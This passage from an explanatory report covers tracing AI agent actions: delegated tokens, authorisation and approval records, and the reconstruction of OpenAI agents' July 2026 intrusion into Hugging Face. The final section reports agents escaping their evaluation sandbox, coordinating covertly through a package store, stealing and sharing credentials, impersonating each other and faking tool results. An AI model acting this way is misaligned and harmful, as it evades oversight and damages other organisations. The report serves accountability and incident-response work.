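    "sub": "cleanup-agent, run 7ac0",
    "act": { "sub": "ops-2, run 5e1b" }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" identifies the person, "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token, and each "act" identifies an actor, with the most recent actor outermost.

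This works only if the agent identifies itself. If ops-2 sends the analyst's token without its own, the server can issue only a token that names the analyst. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. Even when the server receives both tokens, the one it issues need not name both parties. The company should therefore check the tokens its server issues, not just those its agents send.

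The provider's log will differ according to what the agent presents:

| What the agent presents | Who appears in the log | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own token | The analyst | The agent and the run |
| The shared account's password | The account | The analyst, the agent and the run |
| An account used only by ops-2 | ops-2 | The analyst and the run |
| A delegated token | The analyst, each agent and each run | Nobody, if every exchange added its actor |

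When an agent uses a borrowed user token, the log is misleading because it names a person who did not send the request. In this respect, a borrowed token is worse than a shared account, which only makes the log vague. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents running under a user's local account undermine non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that nobody can plausibly deny an action. The company might blame the analyst for the agent's deletion, or an analyst who personally deleted a volume could blame the agent.

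Each step in the chain should also narrow the authority, a principle that Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation. For example, ops-2 might have permission to delete any volume but request a token for the sub-agent that covers only the volumes in the runbook. That would protect most of the company's data, but not V7, which the runbook listed by mistake.

Token exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling the analyst's token won't necessarily cancel the ones derived from it. The authorisation server should log every exchange, with identifiers for the tokens it received and issued. During an incident, the company can use the log to find every derived token that still works. Afterwards, it can use the log to rebuild the chain of exchanges.

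### Longer chains and unfinished standards

Under Jones and colleagues' specification, a service deciding whether to allow a request must ignore the previous actors, which are "informational only". If the company had forbidden ops-2 to delete anything, the storage provider could not refuse the sub-agent's request just because ops-2 was a previous actor in the chain, so the authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange.

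The history can still help an investigator, but it is less dependable when several organisations handle the tokens. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the specification has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across successive exchanges. They propose six versions of the actor chain, which differ in whether the chain is only declared or can be verified cryptographically, and in whether it discloses the full path, part of it or only the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that there is no consistent way to classify actors, so someone reading the log might not know whether "cleanup" is an agent or an ordinary script.

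Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised a particular agent's action at the third or fourth step of a chain. They want agent identity systems to be designed from first principles. NIST, by contrast, argues in its post that credential sharing, long-lived keys and overly broad access have troubled identity systems for decades, and that established standards such as OAuth are the right foundation.

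NIST's own work on agents is at an early stage. In the February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether the identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how an organisation can tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November talk, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses but still describes the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

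The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has moved somewhat faster. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was still an individual submission when Otsuka and colleagues described it. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with a draft of its own. The IETF (2026) text from July applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol, which is similar to NIST's approach.

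NIST has the better argument about V7. One company controls the analyst's login, the agents and the authorisation server, so it could record the whole chain with existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues are more persuasive about chains that cross several organisations, each with its own server and logs. NIST's project will not address these chains at first, since the concept paper leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would be little help to the owner of a public website that another company's agent visits.

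### What the shared account hides

The provider's entry for V7 leaves four questions open, and each needs something different.

| Unknown from the provider's log | What would resolve it |
|---|---|
| Which agent and run sent the request? | An actor field containing the run identifier |
| Whom was the agent working for? | A subject field |
| Could an intruder have used the password? | A signature made with a key that only ops-2 holds |
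| Who answers for the agent's permissions? | A register of agents and owners |

If the company could add only one field, it should be the actor field with the run identifier. The run identifier leads to the transcript, and from there to the saved context, the model and probably the person who set the task. But the authorisation server has to supply the actor field, after checking a credential that belongs to one agent. If the agents still shared a password and wrote their own names into requests, any agent or intruder could write "ops-2".

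A signature helps rule out an intruder. Under a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the server ties a token to a private key, and the agent signs each request with that key. Someone who copied the token from a log could not use it without the key, but an intruder who had taken over the agent's computer could use both, so the company would also have to check the computer.

Shared credentials seem to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. Vendors' surveys are not especially reliable, but NIST also heard about the practice from organisations that commented on its concept paper.

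### Recording an authorisation check

In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct failures and assign responsibility. To do this, an organisation must know who made the request, what its software decided about it, and on what basis.

A record of an authorisation check is sufficient if an independent person can use it to repeat the decision, get the same result, and confirm that the request that ran was the one the software checked. This is an invented record for V7, written by the storage provider's software:

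| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Requester | svc-ops |
| Action | Delete volume |
| Resource | V7, permanent identifier vol-0c7e, region eu-1 |
| Inputs to the decision | Account active; volume not attached to a server |
| Policy | Version 12, hash 66d1..., rule 4: "svc-ops may delete any volume" |
| Result | Allowed |
| Time | 09:14:10.7 |
| Proof of the request | Hash d47a... at the check, and d47a... at execution |

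With individual credentials, the first line would include analyst-14, ops-2 and run 5e1b. The permanent identifier distinguishes this volume from any later one called V7.

The list of inputs shows what the check tested, which was one of the company's original questions. The software checked whether the account was active and whether the volume was attached, but not whether V7 was a production volume. The software should also record refusals.

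The last line matters because software can change a request after the check, for instance by filling in a default or retrying. Without proof that the request executed was the one checked, the company could have a record of permission to delete V3 and a log of V7 being deleted, with no way to tell whether these were two requests or one that had changed.

To prove that the executed request is the one it approved, the checking software computes a hash of the complete request, including a single-use number, and signs the hash together with its decision. Just before execution, the component that carries out the request recomputes the hash and stops if the two differ. The single-use number prevents anyone from reusing the decision to authorise a second, identical request.

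A signed token may not be enough on its own. The proof tokens that Otsuka and colleagues describe cover the request's method (such as "delete"), its address, the time and a single-use number. If the volume's name is in the body of the request instead of the address, the signature doesn't cover it. Otsuka and colleagues also note that the Model Context Protocol provides no verifiable link between a tool call and the consent or policy decision that justified it. The company would have to add this link itself.

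### Why today's policy can't explain yesterday's decision

An authorisation decision depends on the request, the policy and the facts that the software reads. For a request *r*, a policy *p* and inputs *x*,

decision = *f*(*r*, *p*, *x*),

where *f* is the program that applies the policy. Any of the last three can change after the incident.

Suppose that at 11:00 the company introduces version 13 of its policy, which forbids svc-ops to delete production volumes. An investigator who tests the 09:14 request against the new policy will see it refused, and might wrongly conclude that the agent bypassed the check. If the company had instead relaxed its policy after the incident, a deletion that the old policy forbade would appear to have been allowed.

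The record needs the input values that the software read at the time as well as version 12 of the policy, because the inputs change too. V7 no longer exists, so nobody can ask the provider whether it is attached. An employee who had a valid permission on the day may have lost it after moving to another job. The record also needs the version of the program, since a bug fix could change the result even if the policy and inputs stayed the same.

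Booth and colleagues ask whether policies could update automatically as an agent's circumstances change, for instance when it gains access to a new tool. A policy might then have dozens of versions in a day, and a hash of the exact text would identify a version where a date would not. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that authorisation policies should be cryptographically signed. A signature shows who issued a policy and that nobody has altered it since, but the decision record still has to show which policy the software used.

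### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

The agent destroyed the disk of a working database with two calls, and there were grounds to allow each one. The first detached the volume, V7, which is routine maintenance. The second deleted V7, which was unattached by then.

A check that looks at one request at a time will miss this. The company could add recent history to the check's inputs and refuse to delete any volume that was attached in the past 24 hours. It should keep that history for each volume, not for each agent, because if ops-1 had detached V7 and ops-3 had deleted it, neither agent's own history would have looked suspicious.

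Reading data can cause the same problem. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources. For example, an analyst might be allowed to see a list of employees by job title and a table of salaries by job title. If only one person has a given title, combining the two reveals that person's salary. The access check on each file would be correct, so the investigator would also need to know which files the agent had combined.

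Otsuka and colleagues describe MAPL, a policy language that can restrict the order in which an agent uses its tools and set conditions that must hold before and after each call. Such a policy could stop an agent from detaching and then deleting the same volume. It only works for combinations of actions that someone has anticipated, so investigators also need the records of permitted requests to find ones that nobody anticipated.

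Sardianos and colleagues worry about harm spread across interchangeable agents, where stopping any one of them would not have prevented the harm. They call this "attribution laundering" when agents do it to defeat an investigation, but it could also happen by accident. If all three operations agents used the same runbook, ops-1 might have deleted V7 in the afternoon even if ops-2 had been switched off that morning. The company would be right to record that ops-2 deleted the volume, but replacing ops-2 would not make the other volumes safer.

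### The cost and privacy of individual credentials

Issuing short-lived credentials for every run puts little load on an authorisation server. If a company has 1,000 runs a day, each lasting 30 minutes, and tokens expire after five minutes, each run needs six tokens. The server then issues 6,000 tokens a day, or about one every 14 seconds. Sub-agents would increase this number.

The larger drawbacks are the engineering work and a new single point of failure. If the authorisation server is down for more than five minutes, every agent loses access. Tokens that last an hour would reduce this risk, but would give a thief longer to use a stolen one.

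Otsuka and colleagues warn that verification overhead could grow with the square of the number of agents if they all communicate with one another. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is three for three agents and 4,950 for 100. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the overhead at this scale. The company's agents mostly call a few services and seldom contact each other, so its overhead would probably grow roughly in line with the number of calls.

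Short-lived tokens help an investigator by narrowing the list of suspects. If the token belonged to run 5e1b and was valid from 09:10 to 09:15, only someone who had access to it during those five minutes could have misused it. With an old shared password, the suspects include everyone who has learned it since the company last changed it. Short-lived tokens would not have saved V7, however, since detaching and deleting it took only 37 seconds.

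Better attribution also means more surveillance. Once each request names the person, the agent and the run, the logs show what every employee asked an agent to do and when. Otsuka and colleagues argue that useful forensic logs have to link events across agents and time, that meaningful privacy requires unlinking them, and that no current framework achieves both. Cryptographic methods that hide a credential's contents don't solve this, because the pattern of checks remains visible.

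Their conclusion is a little too pessimistic for a single company, because it can let different people see different parts of the same records. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal data as possible in tokens and allow pseudonymous users. The company could give the analyst a different pseudonym with each outside provider and restrict access to the table linking pseudonyms to names. Providers would find it harder to combine their logs, but an authorised investigator could still identify the analyst. This would not protect employees from misuse by the company itself, and the timing of requests might still reveal an employee's identity.

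The company could also show outside providers only the current actor and keep the full chain to itself. The provider's log would then no longer be independent evidence that the sub-agent had been working for ops-2 or the analyst. In an earlier IETF version of their draft, Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that its profiles offer different trade-offs between accountability, auditability and privacy.

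The company should first give individual credentials to agents that can delete data, spend money, publish anything or read confidential files. Agents that only read public documentation can continue to share a read-only account for now.

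## Human approval

The approval system's log has one line about the clean-up, with the engineer's name, the time 09:12 and the word "approved". The model did not request the deletion of V7 until 09:14, so the engineer can't have seen or agreed to that request at 09:12. A manager could easily misread the line as permission to delete V7.

An investigator has to recover everything that the word "approved" leaves out. These are invented findings for V7:

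| Question | Where to look | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | Login record for the approval session | The engineer, from the engineer's own laptop |
| Did that person have authority? | The limits of the engineer's role that day | Yes for routine maintenance, no for deleting another team's data |
| What did the screen display? | A saved copy of the screen | "Clean up unused volumes" |
| What did it omit? | The model's saved input and the state of the system | The name V7, the live database on it, and the instruction about production volumes |
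| How long did the engineer have? | Times of the request and the decision | About half a minute |
| Which exact action did the engineer approve? | Arguments stored with the approval | None |
| Did the action change afterwards? | A comparison of approved and executed arguments | Impossible to tell |

The wording of the request may not show what the engineer saw, because a small screen can cut off a long command. The software should save the screen as it appeared and record whether the engineer opened any hidden details. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had approved an action and then found that the agent did something different from what they expected.

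### Tying an approval to one action

European payment rules deal with a similar problem. When a customer confirms a remote payment, the confirmation code must match the amount and payee that the customer sees, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents. Their design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a separate machine that the agent can't control. For V7 it could work like this:

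1. The agent's software sends the gateway the complete tool call. The gateway fills in any defaults and adds the volume's permanent identifier, vol-0c7e.
2. The gateway displays the final arguments to the engineer. It writes the screen itself and labels any explanation from the agent as unverified.
3. The gateway hashes the arguments and adds a single-use number.
4. If the engineer approves, the engineer's phone signs the combination with a private key. The gateway saves the signature, the time, a copy of the screen and an expiry, perhaps five minutes later.
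5. The gateway refuses to run the call if the approval has expired, has already been used or no longer matches the arguments.
6. Otherwise, it marks the approval as used and runs the call.

The engineer's approval at 09:12 would not have authorised the deletion, because "clean up unused volumes" has no arguments to hash. The gateway would have requested approval again at 09:14, on a screen that named V7. Ideally, the screen would also have shown that a database had been writing to V7 nine seconds earlier.

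The gateway has to write the approval screen because an agent's description can be accurate and still leave out the important part. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in somebody else. They showed the request to 15 language models acting as reviewers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read a screen the gateway had built from the call. The reviewers were models, so this doesn't show how often people would notice the extra recipient.

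Even a signed approval doesn't prove that the engineer understood the request. The phone signs whatever the approval page sends it and can't confirm what the page displayed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) makes a similar point about hashes, which don't prove that a record is true or that anyone had authority. The facts behind a request can also change while its arguments stay the same. If a server starts using a volume after the engineer approves deleting that volume, the hash will still match. A short expiry reduces this risk, and the gateway can recheck the most important facts before it runs the call.

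Many tools for building agents don't yet tie approvals to actions this closely. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could test eight approval mechanisms for this property. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let the action change after approval. Five mechanisms let someone reuse an approval by restoring the run to an earlier state. By their reading of the interfaces, none of the tools produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. These results cover the tools' standard features, and a team could add some of the missing protection itself.

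### Approvals that cover more than one action

When someone approves a class of actions, as the engineer did, the company can keep most of the convenience of approving them together by listing the volumes at the time of approval and hashing the list. The engineer would have seen "V3, V7 and V12", and any other volume would have needed a new approval. If a list is impractical, the record should contain the exact rule and the facts that made each volume fit it. A rule such as "not attached for 30 days" would have excluded V7, which the agent had just detached.

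Standing permission goes further, because a person gives it once and the software applies it until somebody withdraws it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be tired of the prompts. The log should therefore identify the rule that allowed an action, who created it and when. An investigator who sees only "approved by engineer, 09:14" may think the engineer made a decision then, when in fact the engineer clicked "don't ask again" in March.

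People who give standing permission may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people don't need to approve every action if they can step in when it matters. This is reasonable for work that people can undo, but the agent detached and deleted V7 in 37 seconds, so the engineer could have stepped in only if they had been watching at the time.

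### Review by another model

In August 2026 Anthropic made a model the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and the reviewer reasons at length only about requests the filter flags.

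Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had already consented. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which was not permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could make the same mistake with "clean up unused volumes".

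The company should keep the same records for the reviewing model as for the agent, and record that a model made the decision. If the fast filter allows a request, there will be no explanation to save, so an investigator would have to run the reviewer again on the saved input to learn how reliably it allows such a request. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems, and deleting V7 was such a change.

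### How well people review requests

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Surveys can't settle whether users are careless either, because people may well overstate how careful they are.

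A better test is to plant a harmful request and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

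Anthropic sells the product that did very well in this comparison. The testers also risked nothing of their own, so an engineer working on a live database might be more careful. But the sample is large, and the decline over a session fits what people say about repeated prompts.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval screen helps. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file in its request contains raw invoice rows.

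| What the screen displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

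The fourth screen may not be better than the third, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Hossain and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance. Still, harmful approvals fell at every step, and people who saw only the exact arguments approved 43.3% of the harmful requests. Tying the approval to "delete vol-0c7e" would therefore be a weak safeguard if the engineer didn't know what was on that volume.

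These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are harmful. If reviewers see only a short description, the harmful share of the requests they approve is

(0.05 × 0.550) ÷ (0.05 × 0.550 + 0.95 × 0.917) ≈ 3.1%.

With the fourth screen, about 1.5% of approved requests are harmful. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the share is at least 4.4%, barely lower than the 5% of requests that are harmful before review. The 4.4% assumes that reviewers approve every harmless request and reject every harmful one they notice.

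People also approve actions that they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. The two approval rates are not fully comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked, but the group with rules also blocked fewer of the extra actions overall, about 40% compared with 60%.

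Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since users can agree to more than they requested. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. More worryingly, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. In the group with standing rules, a person had approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead, yet participants reported a high sense of control. An engineer's statement that "I was in control of the agent" is therefore not good evidence that they were.

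### Informed decision or shifted blame

An approval may show that somebody weighed an action and accepted the risk. It may also let a company blame an employee for a decision that nobody could have made properly with the information on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

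A disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 led to a public dispute over its cause. An anonymous source told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", TechTarget reports. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the disruption affected a single service in one region, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo, also citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but in this case the agent had the engineer's permissions and could make the change without approval.

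These accounts can all be true, because an engineer's role can be too broad and a company can also be wrong to let an agent inherit it. To divide responsibility, an investigator would need Kiro's settings at the time, any approval request the engineer saw, and the record of who granted the role. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it did not regard the problem as one engineer's mistake.

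Five kinds of evidence help to separate an informed decision from shifted blame:

| Evidence | Informed decision | Shifted blame |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | It named the target and the likely consequence | It gave a general or misleading description |
| Time and workload | The approver had time to think and few other requests | The approver had seconds, after dozens of similar prompts |
| Means of checking | The approver could look up the target | The relevant facts were in systems the approver couldn't open |
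| Freedom to refuse | People had refused requests without trouble | Refusing would have held up urgent work or led to criticism |
| Planted test requests | The approver usually caught them | Approvers usually missed them, and the company knew |

An investigator should also check whether the information the approver saw was true. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, participants were widely susceptible to deception through an agent. An approver who made a sensible decision based on false information is not to blame for the result, unless the falsehood was easy to spot.

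Some approvers should be held responsible, because people who never answer for their approvals have little reason to read the requests. The engineer would bear much of the responsibility if they had seen that V7 held a live database, had time to check, and approved the deletion anyway. Approving a general clean-up may have been careless if the screen let the engineer ask which volumes it covered. If the screen offered only "approve" and "refuse", the company should first consider the responsibility of the people who designed the screen and allowed its use for authorising deletions.

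## How investigators reconstructed the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies and several outside services each had part of the evidence, whereas one company had nearly all the evidence about V7. Until 20 July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that the other was investigating the same agents.

Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI followed with a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave an outside view of how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

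The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally. Agents found ways to leave each other messages in Artifactory, and later to reach the internet through it. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

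### The sequence of events

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to see which succeed. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had administrator control, which the agents had gained on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the routes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages.

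Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of agents but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

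On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research infrastructure. OpenAI did not connect this activity with Hugging Face until 20 July, and it made the connection public the next day.

### How the two investigations met

The agents had been storing stolen credentials and attack tools in somebody else's account at an outside file-storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. When OpenAI preserved files from that account, it found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies then found three matches:

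| Evidence | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Among the files from the storage account | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them |
| Hostname | The name of OpenAI's own Artifactory server | The same name appeared |
| External account | The agents' store for files and tools | The same account appeared |

OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. This caution was justified, because two intruders can steal the same credential, and these agents had found some of theirs on the public internet. The storage account was also weak evidence by itself, since its login had leaked publicly too. The hostname of an internal OpenAI server is much harder to explain as a coincidence. Together, the three pieces of evidence left little doubt that the companies were investigating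 the same incident.

Neither company could have reconstructed the incident from its own records. Hugging Face knew which systems the intruder had reached and which credentials it had taken, but not which model had chosen the commands, what task the model had, or how many agents took part. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's disclosure "the victim's view".

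OpenAI had transcripts that included the agents' instructions and reasoning, and many of the commands used in the attack. But it had launched tens of thousands of agents, and until 19 July nobody had a strong reason to search their transcripts for an attack on another company. The transcripts also could not show everything that had changed at Hugging Face. For example, OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials in the storage account were ones an intruder had taken.

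The companies might have made the match sooner. By 16 July Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise (traces such as account names and addresses that other organisations can look for in their own logs), but its public disclosure did not list them. If Hugging Face had the hostname or the storage account's name by 17 July, it could have shared that information when OpenAI made contact, three days before the match. A victim has good reasons not to publish such details while an intruder may still be active, but it could share them in confidence with the major AI developers and ask whether anyone recognises them.

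### What shared credentials did to attribution

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential. As with the shared account in the V7 example, investigators could not tell from the login which agent had written a message or made a request.

The agents made attribution even harder by sharing stolen credentials. On 11 July one agent obtained a credential for Hugging Face's production systems and posted it on the message board, where an agent in a separate evaluation run found and used it. A log of that credential's use would not show that a second agent had started using it. Some of the other credentials belonged to real Hugging Face users, so a log of account names would have attributed the agents' actions to those users.

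The names on the message board were not reliable either. Agents chose their own handles and could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could check their signatures, but by the end of that day they had signed only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages. One agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

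Wijk and colleagues solved most of this problem by taking messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the tool call that had written each one. This ties a message to a particular run even if the agent used a stolen login and a false name, and it worked for nearly all of a random sample. Hugging Face could not have done the same, because OpenAI had the transcripts.

### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

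*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, which says the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. The actions came from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an outside service where they ran programs. With these logs, Hugging Face could trace the agents' activity from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before they entered its production systems.

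noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
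| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

Of the 17,613 actions, 4,914 (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July, so the total is not the number of actions the agents took inside Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face had to correct a similar confusion about duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only two to three of those days.

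The total is also a minimum, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. OpenAI's report describes agents that worked through other routes, including Artifactory and a website screenshot service, which the sandbox's logs might not cover.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two sources that OpenAI gave them. One was a copy of the main message board, made on 20 July, with 1.2 million entries. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them, so the entries made up just over 70,000 separate messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

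Investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular, which shows that the commands alone revealed little about who was giving them.

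The figure of 700 comes from a language model that was instructed to count any activity that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. The number of agents that ran commands inside Hugging Face was presumably smaller.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and assumed that the entries in between were evenly spaced. If entry *m* has the known time *t*ₘ and entry *n* has the known time *t*ₙ, the estimated time of entry *k* between them is

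*t*ₖ = *t*ₘ + (*t*ₙ − *t*ₘ)(*k* − *m*)/(*n* − *m*).

For example, if an agent's 40th entry dates from 10:00 and its 60th from 10:10, the estimated time of the 50th is 10:05. A single slow command would make this estimate inaccurate.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the method's error because known times tend to occur close together, and the researchers expect larger errors where known times are sparse. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July, but not to determine which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

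### Using AI models to read the evidence

Hugging Face's log of the attack was too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the company ran AI agents over it to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

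Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters, even though they were working at OpenAI's offices with its permission. OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. An organisation that expects to use AI in an investigation should therefore check beforehand, as Hugging Face also concludes, that it has a capable model that will accept malicious material.

The METR and Redwood investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript, picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote well over a thousand pages of results. These were often hard to follow and did not always emphasise the most important findings.

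Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong:

- An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception missed the agents' practice of faking the results of their tool calls. A later search found it in at least 96 transcripts, but still missed a known case.
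- The model could not reliably distinguish messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so they merged the two categories.

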